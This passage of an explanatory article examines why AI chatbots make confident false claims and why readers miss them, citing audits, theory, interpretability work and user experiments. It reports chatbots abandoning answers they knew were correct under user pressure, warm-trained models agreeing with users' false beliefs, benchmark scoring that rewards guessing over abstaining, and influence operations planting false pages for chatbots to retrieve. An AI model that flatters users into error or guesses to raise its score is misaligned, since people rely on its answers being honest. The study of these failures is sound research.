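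The audit records what a chatbot repeated but not its source, so it cannot show how many of the errors came from retrieved pages. But people plant false pages for chatbots to find. The August 2025 tests included a claim from the Russian influence operation Storm-1516 that Igor Grosu, the leader of Moldova's parliament, had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep. Shortly after such a story appears, most of the pages that mention it may be the ones spreading it. In that case, a search for the claim mostly returns pages that support it, and a chatbot that stays close to its sources will repeat it.

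NewsGuard's audits show no clear trend. Its *AI False Claims Monitor* found a rate of 28.49% in June 2025, two months before the 35%, which NewsGuard attributed to a surge of breaking news, including the war between Israel and Iran. Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) reports just over 28% for eleven chatbots on ten false claims. With only ten claims in an audit, the choice of claims could easily move the result by several points.

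A test from August 2026 is more encouraging. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), journalists and two NewsGuard researchers wrote 30 questions based on false narratives from China, Iran and Russia that had first appeared since December 2025. The chatbots did surprisingly well, but the summaries at the top of search results needed more caution, depending on the product. Those summaries also draw on web pages, so having a source cannot explain why some systems did better than others. The difference may be how well they judge the source. Because the test used newer chatbots and different claims than NewsGuard's audits did, it is too early to conclude that false claims have declined.

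### Which false claims a source removes

A simple model helps to sort these results. Suppose that a share f of a chatbot's claims follow the source, and that a share w of those are false because the source is wrong. The remaining claims come from the model's memory, where a share m are false. The overall rate of false claims is then

e = f × w + (1 − f) × m

Without a source, the rate of false claims would be m, so the source lowers it by f × (m − w). The source therefore helps only if it is more reliable than the model's memory on that question. Suppose a model would get 40% of claims about an obscure painter wrong from memory (m), its source is wrong 2% of the time (w), and it follows the source for 90% of its claims (f). The rate drops from 40% to 5.8%. Now suppose the subject is a story planted yesterday, the source is wrong 30% of the time, and a cautious model would be wrong 10% of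 the time from memory. If the model again follows the source for 90% of its claims, the rate rises from 10% to 28%, and following the source more closely would raise it further.

Sources therefore help most with wrong names, dates and numbers about real but little-known things, where the model's memory is poor and a decent reference page exists. They also remove most invented publications, as HalluHard shows. They do little against popular misconceptions if the search returns pages that repeat them, and they can introduce outdated facts, as with Henry and Monaco. A false premise in the user's question goes uncorrected unless the search finds a page that contradicts it, and a query based on the premise may favor pages that support it.

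The formula leaves out misreading, in which a chatbot attributes to a reliable page something the page does not contain. Such a claim may be less accurate than the model's unaided memory. In HalluHard, misreadings made up most of the errors that remained on research questions after search. Better search results alone will not prevent them if the model never opens the document, or opens it and writes something else.

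## Why do false claims sound as fluent and confident as true ones?

A chatbot writes every sentence one token at a time, whether it takes the claim from the supplied page, recalls it from training or makes it up. This process produces both the style and the content of a reply, so an invented date is written as fluently as a real one.

In November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for, an example they report in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" and DeepSeek "Perfect Guard Group Buy". Claude named an investment fund on the New York Stock Exchange whose name does not fit the letters. All three were wrong, and none said so or asked for context. Each reply still had the form of a correct answer, with a full name and a little supporting detail.

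### Filling a gap with the right kind of word

Suppose a chatbot has written "The founders started the company in" and is about to generate the next token. The table gives invented probabilities for two companies, both founded in 1962. The first company's founding year appears thousands of times in the training data, while the second's never appears.

| Next token | Famous company | Obscure company |
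|---|---|---|
| 1962 (correct) | 93% | 3% |
| 1998 | 1% | 7% |
| 2001 | 0.5% | 6% |
| Any other year | 3.5% | 82% |
| Something other than a year | 2% | 2% |

In both columns, the model puts 98% of the probability on years, because a year nearly always follows these words in ordinary text. The columns differ only in how that 98% is divided among the years. If the decoding rule takes the most likely token, the chatbot writes 1962 for the famous company and 1998 for the obscure one. If the rule instead picks a token at random according to these probabilities, the chatbot gives the right year for the obscure company 3% of the time and a wrong year 95% of the time.

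The reader sees a single year in either case, and the words around it are identical. The screen doesn't show that one year had a probability of 93% and the other 7%.

A chatbot that has written "The company was founded in" could in theory continue with "a year that I can't confirm". But people who don't know when a company began rarely write a sentence about its founding year. They look it up or leave it out, so the training data contains few sentences that start confidently and then admit ignorance. It is easiest for the chatbot to decline before it starts the sentence. Once it has written "1998", that year also affects later tokens, and the reply may go on to describe the company as a product of the dot-com boom.

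A source helps here only if it contains the missing fact. A page that gives the year might raise the 3% in the right-hand column to 90%. A page that names the founders but gives no date would barely change the column. This is presumably how GPT-2 came to date a modern chain of sweet shops to the late 1800s.

### Why true training data still leads to errors

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model trained only on true statements can still produce false ones when it has finished pretraining and has had no further training. The proof links writing to the easier task of judging whether a given text is valid.

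They divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and assume that the training data contains no errors. Then they imagine a test. Half of its items are valid texts, which appear as often as they do in the training distribution, and the other half are random errors. Any language model can take this test, because it gives every text a probability. A text counts as "valid" if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and as an "error" otherwise. For every model,

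error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate on the test − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is small when a question has many more wrong answers than right ones. The last term, δ, compares the total probability the model gives to texts above the cutoff with how often those texts really occur. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve its training score just by scaling those probabilities up or down.

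For example, suppose the training data never mentions a certain person's birthday, and the model has learned to answer such questions with a date. It can do no better than give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the cutoff is 1/364, just above the probability of every date. The model therefore labels all dates as errors, which is correct for the false dates but wrong for the true one, and its error rate on the test is 50%. With questions included, V contains two valid replies, the true date and "I don't know". With δ at zero, the formula gives a minimum error rate of 2 × 0.5 − 2/364, or about 99.5%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

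A model that replied "I don't know" to everything would make no errors, but it would match its training data very poorly, and δ would be large. The errors therefore come from the goal of pretraining, which is to imitate text that mostly answers questions.

Kalai and colleagues then estimate how many facts cause this problem, using an idea from Alan Turing. Suppose a model trains on a hundred million statements of people's birthdays, and 20% of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. So many single mentions suggest that many other people are missing from the data. Turing's method estimates that about 20% of further statements from the same distribution would be about someone new. A pretrained model can only guess those birthdays, so it should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It will rarely get a country's capital wrong, because every capital appears in the data many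 times.

The exact theorem is weaker than this summary for small amounts of data, because it subtracts several terms, including (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N training examples. That term is about 1.5 percentage points for a hundred million examples but 12 points for one million. The theorem also assumes that each answer is random and unrelated to anything else. Birthdays nearly fit this assumption, but founding years do not, since a company that makes phone apps cannot have been founded in 1890.

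*Innovation* (2026) also points out that the 2024 version of the framework, by Kalai and Vempala, defines errors only by reference to the training data. Under that version, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 version allows any set of statements to be defined as errors, including false claims in the ordinary sense, but it still assumes that the training data contains no errors. Real training data repeats many misconceptions, so the true error rate should be higher than the theorem's minimum.

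Models also make errors when the question contains all the information they need. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. It receives the word as a few tokens of several letters each. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled the word out and correctly counted one D.

### Why guessing pays

After pretraining, developers train a model further, partly so that it will decline to answer when it does not know. Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests used to compare models discourage this, because most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". In the example above, the model gives 1998 a 7% chance of being right, so answering 1998 has an expected score of 0.07 points, while abstaining scores zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used this kind of scoring, and the tenth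 gave only partial credit for abstaining.

On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly every question and got more than three quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors, but o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy, so it would rank higher on an ordinary leaderboard.

The experiment in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* found the same trade-off in four leading models of late 2025. Each model answered the 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice and then compared its two answers. If they were consistent it gave the first one, and otherwise it abstained. The published scores imply these results, to within about a point:

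| Model | Correct | Wrong | Correct with the check | Wrong with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers for the first three models and a third for Opus 4.5. It also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who cares about the usual headline score has a reason to leave the check out.

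The proposed remedy is to penalize wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold. If an answer has probability p of being right, it earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive exactly when p is greater than t, so a model should answer only when its confidence is above t. The last column of the table shows the formula's value for an answer with a 60% chance of being right.

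| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Average score for answering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 |

(The 2025 paper misprints the penalty at 0.75 as 2.) Ordinary benchmarks use the first row, and the net score in AA-Omniscience uses the second.

When the questions stated the rule, the consistency check improved all four models' scores at every penalty, including zero, which would give developers a reason to adopt it. The models also abstained more as the penalty rose, but still far too rarely. Without the check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering.

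### Objections to the exam argument

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested whether smaller models follow a stated rule for when to abstain, using 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that instruction in place, however, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the abstention rate by less than one point, when it should have increased it. The explicit option to abstain therefore affected the models' behavior much more than the penalty for errors did.

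Poor self-knowledge cannot fully explain this. In another part of the test, Moon told the models how likely a candidate answer was to be correct, so they only had to compare that probability with the threshold. They averaged 0.04 on a scale from 0 (ignoring the threshold) to 1 (following it exactly).

These results are evidence against using the stated rule as a quick fix for small models. They are weaker evidence against changing the benchmarks, because Kalai and colleagues want developers to select and improve models under the new scoring, and these models had not been developed that way. Moon did train one 7-billion-parameter model to base its decisions on the threshold, but it did not consistently follow thresholds missing from its training.

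A more basic objection is that no experiment described here trains the same model under both kinds of scoring, so it is unclear how much of the guessing would disappear if the incentive to guess were removed. Chatbot users also rarely state how confident they want an answer to be, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, so a model that abstains well under a stated rule may still guess without one.

Researchers also disagree about whether a language model can avoid false claims altogether. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that theoretical limits and imperfect data guarantee some hallucination, and that the way models are scored makes it worse. Kalai and colleagues think hallucination is inevitable only for pretrained models that match their training data. They point out that a program with a database of answers and a calculator could handle a fixed set of questions and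 decline all others. This is a valid counterexample, but the program would be a very limited chatbot. In practice, the dispute is over how many useful answers a developer would have to give up to avoid false ones. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of their paper for general readers, still calls hallucinations "a fundamental challenge for all large language models".

### The decision to answer

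Scoring rules act on a model from outside, but researchers have also looked inside models for the point where a model starts to answer a question it should decline.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes what determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question or declines. The researchers looked for features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognizable concepts, and traced how they influence one another. They found that a circuit, active by default, pushes Claude to reply that it lacks the information. If the question is about the basketball player Michael Jordan, a feature for known entities suppresses this circuit, and Claude answers. If it is about "Michael Batkin", a name Claude does not recognize, the circuit stays active and Claude declines.

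The researchers tested this explanation by switching on the "known answer" features while asking which sport Batkin plays. Claude then answered quite consistently that he plays chess.

The same thing can happen without any interference. A name may be familiar enough to switch off the default even though Claude knows little else about the person. For example, when asked to name a paper by the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude gave the title of a famous paper he did not write, but it declined to answer the same question about a less famous researcher. This may also be why the models in Fan and colleagues' test declined more questions about invented artworks than about real but obscure ones, since they should seldom recognize an invented title but will sometimes recognize an obscure one.

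The default seems to come from the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. Outside the chat format, the same model completed the phrase "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". But the evidence covers only one older model and very short questions, and Anthropic warns that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied the same decision in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. In two of their three question sets, the model receives a text that lacks the answer or part of the evidence for it, as a knowledge-grounded chatbot might. Just before the first token of the reply, they compared the model's scores for the best token to start an answer and the best token to start an abstention. The difference predicted whether the model would answer or abstain in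 97.6% of cases.

The models' scores partly distinguished answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Given one of each, the difference in scores was larger for the answerable question about 81% of the time. But the difference favored answering for 27% of the unanswerable questions, and the rate ranged from 11% for one Qwen model to 41% for one Gemma model.

Nguyen and colleagues traced the decision whether to answer to typically about 5% of each model's components. Components in the earlier layers increased the model's tendency to answer, and components in later layers counteracted it, often too weakly. Even multiplying the later components' output by 1,000 barely reduced the number of unanswerable questions the models answered.

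Claude starts with a push to decline, which recognition overrides, while these models start with a push to answer that caution fails to override. This difference may come from the models or from the methods. In both cases, though, the model is set to answer before it has the fact. It then only has to produce a plausible completion, so the reply reads like any other answer.

### When stored knowledge overrides the source

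A chatbot can also give a false answer even when its source contains the right one, because it learned a different one in training. The source only changes the probabilities of possible answers, so a strong memory from training can outweigh it.

A model trained mostly on text written before Lionel Messi moved to Miami might, without a source, give "Barcelona" a probability of 95% as his club and "Miami" 1%. If a current page then makes Miami 50 times as likely relative to Barcelona, the odds are 95 to 50, and the outdated answer is still almost twice as likely as the correct one. These numbers are invented, and real models do not combine evidence so neatly, but the example shows how a reply can contradict the page it links to without any sign of hesitation.

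*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) distinguishes this context-memory conflict from two others: supplied texts may contradict one another, and a model's own knowledge may be inconsistent, so that rewording a question changes the answer. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) examined how inconsistency in a model's own knowledge relates to context-memory conflict. The researchers asked models about facts that stay the same, facts that change over time and disputed facts. They measured how much the meaning of a model's answers varied, and how much a supplied text changed the answer when it contradicted the model's knowledge.

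The experiment found that, across models, a text was more likely to fail to change the answer when the fact was changeable or disputed. This was the best predictor of resistance, better than the fact's popularity, which developers had previously used to decide when a model needs retrieval. The result is a problem for knowledge-grounded chatbots, because keeping up with changing facts is one of the main reasons to give them a source.

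Increasing a model's attention to its source may not be a simple fix. Earlier research found attention heads, small components that move information between tokens, that seemed to favor either the supplied text or stored knowledge. According to *Memory vs. Context?*, later work showed that these heads can swap roles when the degree of conflict between the two changes slightly. Developers also have to avoid overcorrecting, because models may rely too much on retrieved evidence as well as too little (*Judging Against the Reference*, 2026).

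### Habits learned from conversation

Some unsupported claims come from imitating the people who wrote the training conversations, and the *FaithDial* study reduced them by editing those conversations. This only makes replies follow the source more closely and doesn't add missing facts, so it should do little for questions the source doesn't answer, unless the examples also show the chatbot declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about pretraining. Their minimum error rate holds even if the data has no errors and contains many abstentions.

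A user who insists on a false statement can also make the chatbot more likely to agree with it. The user's messages are part of the conversation x in the formula for a reply, so they can affect the reply in the same way that a source makes its own content more likely.

A team led by the Rochester Institute of Technology (RIT) tested five chatbots with questions about 1,000 popular films and 1,000 popular novels. According to RIT's *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie*, each chatbot produced true and false statements about a work, judged those statements, and then responded to a nudge from the user. One nudge was "What about the scene with the Hitler reference?", often used for a film with no such scene. A follow-up nudge increased agreement with the false claim by 28%. Gemini and DeepSeek accepted and repeated falsehoods nearly half the time, ChatGPT and Grok did so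 less often, and Claude did so least often.

The second step matters most for explaining these errors. A chatbot could label a statement false and then affirm it under pressure, so the error did not come from missing information. The newest version of a model was not always the most resistant to this pressure. The chatbot also made the invented scene convincing by combining the film's characters with historical details about Hitler that a reader could check and find correct.

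The effect also appears outside films. University of Arizona News' *Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument* reports how seven older models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, responded to repeated false statements in long conversations. GPT-3.5 reaffirmed the misinformation most readily and Claude 3.5 Sonnet least. All seven were more vulnerable on obscure topics, which fits the idea that users can more easily displace a weakly stored fact. DeepSeek-R1 appeared the most persuadable, but mainly because the researchers could not reliably interpret its sarcastic answers.

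Some models accepted a false statement, rejected it and then accepted it again within one conversation. Each answer could sound equally confident, so the user's impression would depend on when the conversation ended.

Research backed by UNESCO and University College London extends the finding to 15 models and to climate science. Every model abandoned accurate answers after users pushed back, according to IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims* (2026). "Eventually" means that every model gave in under enough pressure, but it is unclear how much pressure an ordinary user would apply.

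Developers may add to the problem when they train chatbots to be warm and agreeable, since contradicting someone can seem unfriendly. However, these three studies compared finished models, so they cannot separate the effect of such training from that of the user's words.

Pressure can also make a chatbot correct a false answer. In the Arizona study, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 corrected all their errors when given a second chance. Asking "Are you sure?" may therefore turn a false answer into a true one or the reverse, and the user can't tell which has happened from the change alone.

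## Why do readers miss false claims?

Readers may miss a false claim because they notice nothing odd, because they have a doubt but don't look the claim up, or because they look it up and still reach the wrong answer. Each failure needs a different remedy, because a better search tool doesn't help someone who has no doubts, and a warning does little for someone whose search leads to a misleading page. Jake Moffatt apparently saw nothing wrong with the rule that Air Canada's chatbot gave him, and so had no reason to open the linked page that contradicted it.

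Few experiments measure all three failures. Many measure trust instead, which is easy to ask about but doesn't reveal whether anyone spotted the error.

### Ease of reading and details that almost fit

People tend to judge a statement as truer when it is easier to read. Psychologists call this ease processing fluency, and they have varied it without changing the content, such as by printing a statement in a colour that stands out from the background or showing it a second time. Both make people somewhat more likely to call the statement true. The effect of repetition is called the truth effect, and *Plausibility, Persuasion, and Truth* (Vidotto, 2026) lists it among the weaknesses that make readers vulnerable to language models' errors.

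The habit is reasonable in ordinary life. A statement often feels easy because we have met it before, and people who know a subject tend to write about it more clearly than people who are bluffing. Bayes' rule gives the weight that ease deserves:

odds of truth after reading = odds before reading × P(easy | true) / P(easy | false)

Suppose 80% of statements on a subject are true (odds of 4 to 1), and true statements are easy to read 1.5 times as often as false ones. A statement that is easy to read then has an 86% chance of being true (odds of 6 to 1). But a chatbot writes false statements as smoothly as true ones, so ease of reading is hardly evidence of truth, and the probability should stay at about 80%. Readers who still treat ease of reading as a sign of truth will be a little too sure of every sentence the chatbot writes.

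Fluency explains why people tend to believe claims in general, but not why they overlook an error that contradicts something they know. In 1981 the psychologists Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Most answered "two", although they knew the ark was Noah's and the researchers had told them that some questions would contain a mistake. This effect, called the Moses illusion, depends on how well the wrong name fits. Moses and Noah are both Old Testament figures with a story about water, but hardly anyone would miss the error if the question named Richard Nixon. The usual explanation is that readers check only that the words roughly suit the topic before answering, rather than comparing every word with what they remember.

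Chatbots often replace the right name with a similar one. Das and colleagues found that this was the most common kind of wrong name, as when a chatbot gave Steven Spielberg instead of Christopher Nolan, who is also a film director.

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) used several such near misses in an experiment in *The Decision to Verify*. One question was which non-primate animals were the first to show that they recognize themselves in a mirror. The chatbot's wrong answer was Asian elephants, which have passed the mirror test, but bottlenose dolphins passed it earlier. Another question was which single man-eating animal has caused the most deaths. The wrong answer, the Anopheles mosquito, would suit a question about the deadliest kind of animal. The correct answer is the Champawat tigress, but a reader has to keep the word "single" in mind to see that the question is about one individual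 animal.

The Moses illusion affects only people who know the right answer, though, and most people have never heard of the tigress. To tell whether readers overlooked a false claim or didn't know enough to recognize it, researchers have to find out what those readers know.

### Readers who know the subject

Communication scientists at Radboud University in the Netherlands recruited people who had passed a quiz on *The Lord of the Rings* and asked them to judge a chatbot conversation on the same subject. The conversation had four versions, which varied in whether the chatbot's language was fluent or curt and whether the conversation contained false claims. According to Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*, readers rated an eloquent chatbot with incorrect information as highly as a curt one with correct answers.

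It is tempting to conclude that these readers missed the errors, but equal ratings don't show that. Suppose that fluency raises a rating by a points and false claims lower it by b points. The two chatbots then score

fluent with false claims = base + a − b

curt and correct = base

The scores are equal whenever the points gained from good style equal the points lost to false claims. Both could be zero, in which case neither style nor truth mattered to the readers. But the university attributes the result to fluent language, which means that style gained the chatbot some points. If the two effects simply add up, the false claims lost it just as many, and at least some readers must have reacted to them.

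Readers may also notice a false claim but give it little weight, which is a different problem from missing it. Someone who spots a wrong detail about a hobbit may decide that it hardly matters in a chat about a novel, and still rate the chatbot highly for being pleasant to read. The same reader might be less forgiving of an error about a medicine. This is worrying mainly because people decide how far to rely on a chatbot by their overall impression of it, and a pleasant style can offset the effect of errors on that impression.

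The size of an error also affects how readers judge accuracy. In a 2024 study, 419 people rated the accuracy of genuine content and of versions with minor or major hallucinations. They rated the genuine content most accurate and the versions with major hallucinations least accurate. This fits the Moses illusion, in which a wrong detail is harder to notice the closer it is to the right one. Results from experiments with absurd claims may therefore not apply to smaller errors, such as a wrong date or an outdated rule, which are more common than absurd ones in current chatbots' responses.

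### Confidence and length

A reader who doesn't know the answer to a question can still judge how reliable a reply seems. In 2025 the cognitive scientist Mark Steyvers and colleagues showed people questions with a language model's answers and explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. They then compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence in the same answers.

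Calibration is how closely people's average confidence matches the share of answers that are right. If they give answers an 80% chance of being right and only 60% are, they are overconfident by 20 points. Discrimination is how well their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Someone who gives every answer a 60% chance would be perfectly calibrated in this example but would not know which answers to check.

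People who read the models' default explanations overestimated how accurate the answers were. Their confidence was a worse guide than the models' own confidence scores, both to how often the answers were right and to which ones were right. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the models' confidence, both gaps between people and the models narrowed. This is good evidence that wording is part of the problem, because the questions were the same and only the explanations changed.

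Newer experiments had similar results. Chiara Marcoccia, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro asked people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's shirts in *Bend It Like Beckham*. PCWPlus' *A téves AI-tanácsoktól háromszor pontatlanabbak lettek az emberek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes five experiments with 3,132 participants. People who received wrong AI advice gave the right answer a third as often but were more than twice as sure of being right.

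The large drop in accuracy is partly due to the study's design, since anyone who follows advice that is usually wrong will do badly. The rise in confidence is more informative, because few people remember a shirt colour well and the participants could have stayed unsure. They seem to have treated the advice as if it were their own knowledge.

People also judge a chatbot's competence by the wording of a single answer. In a 24-person experiment that Aalborg University described in August 2025, a chatbot answered either confidently or with expressions of doubt. Participants found the confident answers more believable and were more likely to rely mainly on the chatbot when it sounded confident. But some became skeptical when it seemed too sure of itself, especially if it could not back up its answer, and one said that "I'm not sure" felt honest. The experiment was too small to show how common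 each reaction is.

Workplace Insight's *ChatGPT produces half-baked answers most of the time* (2024) summarises an earlier Purdue University study of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions. Researchers found misinformation in 52% of the answers. The answers were also much wordier than human ones, and people tended to trust them because they were polite and well written. That version of ChatGPT is long out of date, so the 52% figure can't be applied to current models. The study also can't separate the effects of length and tone, which the Steyvers experiment does more cleanly.

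A longer reply also gives the reader more claims to check. In one set of evaluations, people relied more on surface cues as the tasks became denser, and accepted answers that were well formed but wrong. The paid annotators in the early studies often disagreed with one another, even though they had the source in front of them and their only task was to judge the reply.

### Warm, chatty and polite chatbots

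Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar found that people were more likely to find a chatbot's false health information credible when it replied in a highly conversational style. The researchers told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person sent the chatbot a sample question, chosen from a set, and received false information in either a highly conversational or a less conversational style. One reply claimed that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer. McVerry (2026) reports the study in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, an article from Penn State University.

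Liao and Sundar explain this through the "negative machine heuristic", the common assumption that machines lack human intuition and judgment. People who would normally discount a machine's advice for this reason do so less when the advice is conversational. But every reply in the experiment was false, so the results can't show whether a conversational style makes people worse at telling true claims from false ones or just makes them trust all claims more.

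Yazan and colleagues gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer already on the screen. For each participant, the chatbot's answers to three randomly chosen questions were wrong. About half the participants had a neutral chatbot and the rest had a warm one. The researchers had the warm chatbot rewrite the neutral answers, so both versions made the same claims. Every warm answer opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and ended with an offer to explore the topic further.

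Participants agreed with the warm chatbot more often than with the neutral one when the answer was wrong. People rated even the neutral chatbot as fairly warm, so a colder comparison might have produced a larger effect.

Training a model to be warm, rather than just rewriting its answers in a warmer tone, can also change the facts in its replies. In April 2026 the Oxford Internet Institute reported on an experiment in which researchers evaluated more than 400,000 responses. Models trained to sound warmer made 10 to 30% more mistakes on topics such as medical advice and conspiracy claims, and were about 40% more likely to agree with users' false beliefs. This supports the suspicion that friendliness contributes to the agreement under pressure described in the previous section. Combined with the result from Yazan and colleagues, it suggests that a warmer chatbot may make more false claims and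 that its users may accept more of them.

A third experiment seems to contradict this. In *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin gave a difficult 30-question quiz to 196 students from a university and a military academy. All but a control group had help from a simulated chatbot, which answered 21 questions correctly and nine falsely. Students with a polite chatbot were modestly better at detecting the false answers than those with a neutral one.

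The researchers used signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell true from false from a general tendency to doubt. If a reader rejects a share H of the false answers and a share F of the correct ones, the usual measure of sensitivity is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A reader who rejects 60% of false answers and 20% of correct ones has a d′ of about 1.1. So does a reader who rejects 80% of false answers and 40% of correct ones. The second reader catches more errors, but only by doubting everything more. With 21 correct and nine false answers, the first reader would judge about 22 of the 30 correctly and the second about 20.

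The students with the polite chatbot were more cautious about its answers and also had slightly higher sensitivity, so the result is more than a rise in suspicion. However, "polite" here meant something quite different from "warm" in the other experiments. Pak and colleagues asked a chatbot to add politeness markers to each answer, and in their published example they also asked it to make the text less conversational and more like an encyclopedia entry.

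That example is about who designed Hearst Castle, a mansion in California. The architect Julia Morgan did, but the false answer credits Giancarlo Fabbroni, an invented Italian immigrant who supposedly worked in secret and died penniless. The neutral version tells this story smoothly. The polite version inserts "With respect" before an awkward sentence about Fabbroni's "solitary night and weekend efforts evading public eye", and ends by recommending "polite further inquiry". Either the stilted prose or that recommendation might well make a reader more careful. If most of the polite answers read like this, readers gave more scrutiny to text that was harder to read, which agrees with the work on processing fluency.

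Pak and colleagues argue instead that a neutral tone can come across as slightly rude, which lowers people's confidence in their own ability and makes them depend on the chatbot. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, because politeness and awkward wording changed together.

### Who checks

Doubt helps readers only if they act on it or already know the right answer. Liao and Sundar compared four groups of participants. One group saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, one had to click a verification button before continuing, one could choose whether to click it, and one had no verification option. Nearly half of the participants who had the choice clicked the button. Trust fell only among people who clicked, not among those who just saw the icon.

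People who chose to check may already have been more doubtful, which would make the optional button look more effective than it was. The compulsory button avoids this problem because everyone had to click it. But because every reply was false, the experiment could not show whether a verification tool also makes people distrust correct answers.

Evidence on plain warnings is mixed. In the 2024 experiment with 419 people, a warning about the dangers of hallucination lowered the rated accuracy of both minor and major errors without significantly affecting the ratings of genuine content, so readers became more discerning rather than just more suspicious. In another experiment, with 508 people, a disclaimer about a chatbot's uncertain training data had no significant effect on how far readers trusted its information about sunscreen, and their existing attitudes mattered more. A warning seems to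 work better when it tells people to expect errors in what they are about to read and they then have to judge its accuracy. Most chatbots display their warnings permanently, and users presumably stop noticing them.

Yazan and colleagues measured whether people check a chatbot's answers more directly than earlier researchers, who had mostly asked people whether they had used other sources. They put a web search button next to the chatbot, let participants use any other website or chatbot, and had them install a browser extension that recorded which pages they opened. Some people checked every answer, often because they thought the questions were too difficult for the chatbot. Others never saw a reason to question it. The decision to check depended mainly on what people already thought of chatbots, including how much they trusted them, rather than on the answer itself.

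This means that people do not aim their checks at the answers that need them. Suppose a reader who doesn't know the answer checks with probability v, whether or not the claim is false, and that a check exposes a false claim with probability s. The share of false claims that survive is

1 − v × s

If readers check half of the claims and 70% of their checks succeed, they miss 65% of the false ones. Making every check succeed would lower this to 50%, while getting readers to check every claim would lower it to 30%. But checking every claim is unrealistic because it would take up most of the time saved by asking a chatbot. Research cited by Yazan and colleagues found that 88% of the utterances in information-seeking conversations contain a claim worth checking.

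### Checks that fail

In this experiment, participants who checked with another AI source, such as a second chatbot or an AI summary in a search engine, were more likely to answer correctly, but those who checked ordinary web pages were not.

The choice of questions at least partly explains why participants missed false claims. Yazan and colleagues looked for questions on which web sources conflict, and gave the chatbot the most common misleading answer from the search results. Participants who searched were therefore likely to find pages that supported the chatbot's answer. Most everyday questions are easier to look up, but the same problem can occur outside the study because a chatbot that searches the web may take a false claim from the same page the reader finds next.

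The advantage of consulting a second AI source is also uncertain. People who know to consult one may be more skilled in general, and participants who were more familiar with chatbots did answer more accurately when the chatbot was wrong. Different chatbots can make the same error, as Full Fact found when several accepted the same fake picture.

The chatbot's answers came with working links, but these accounted for only 1% of the ordinary web pages that participants opened. Those who checked a claim mostly ran their own search, which can show whether the claim is true but not whether the cited page supports it. A citation may therefore reassure many readers who never open it.

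Searching online can even strengthen a false belief. Yazan and colleagues describe five earlier experiments on false news in which searching made people 18 to 22% more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true. In another earlier experiment, people answered medical questions with a chatbot and could also search the web. Searching reduced blind agreement with the chatbot and improved accuracy, but the participants still did worse overall than people who had no chatbot.

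Readers who use a chatbot to check claims can be misled by its mistakes. In a comparison that Yazan and colleagues also cite, people who checked claims with ChatGPT's help were faster than people who read Wikipedia passages and about equally accurate on average. Their accuracy fell when ChatGPT's explanation was wrong, but the explanations were right often enough to make up for this in the average.

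### Prepared replies and real conversations

The experiments differ in how much they let people do, and so in which failure they can detect:

| Experiment | What people did | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Radboud University | Judged a conversation on a subject they knew | Not noticing, but only through ratings |
| Steyvers and colleagues | Estimated the chance that an answer was right | Not noticing |
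| Pak and colleagues | Took a quiz with a simulated chatbot | Not noticing |
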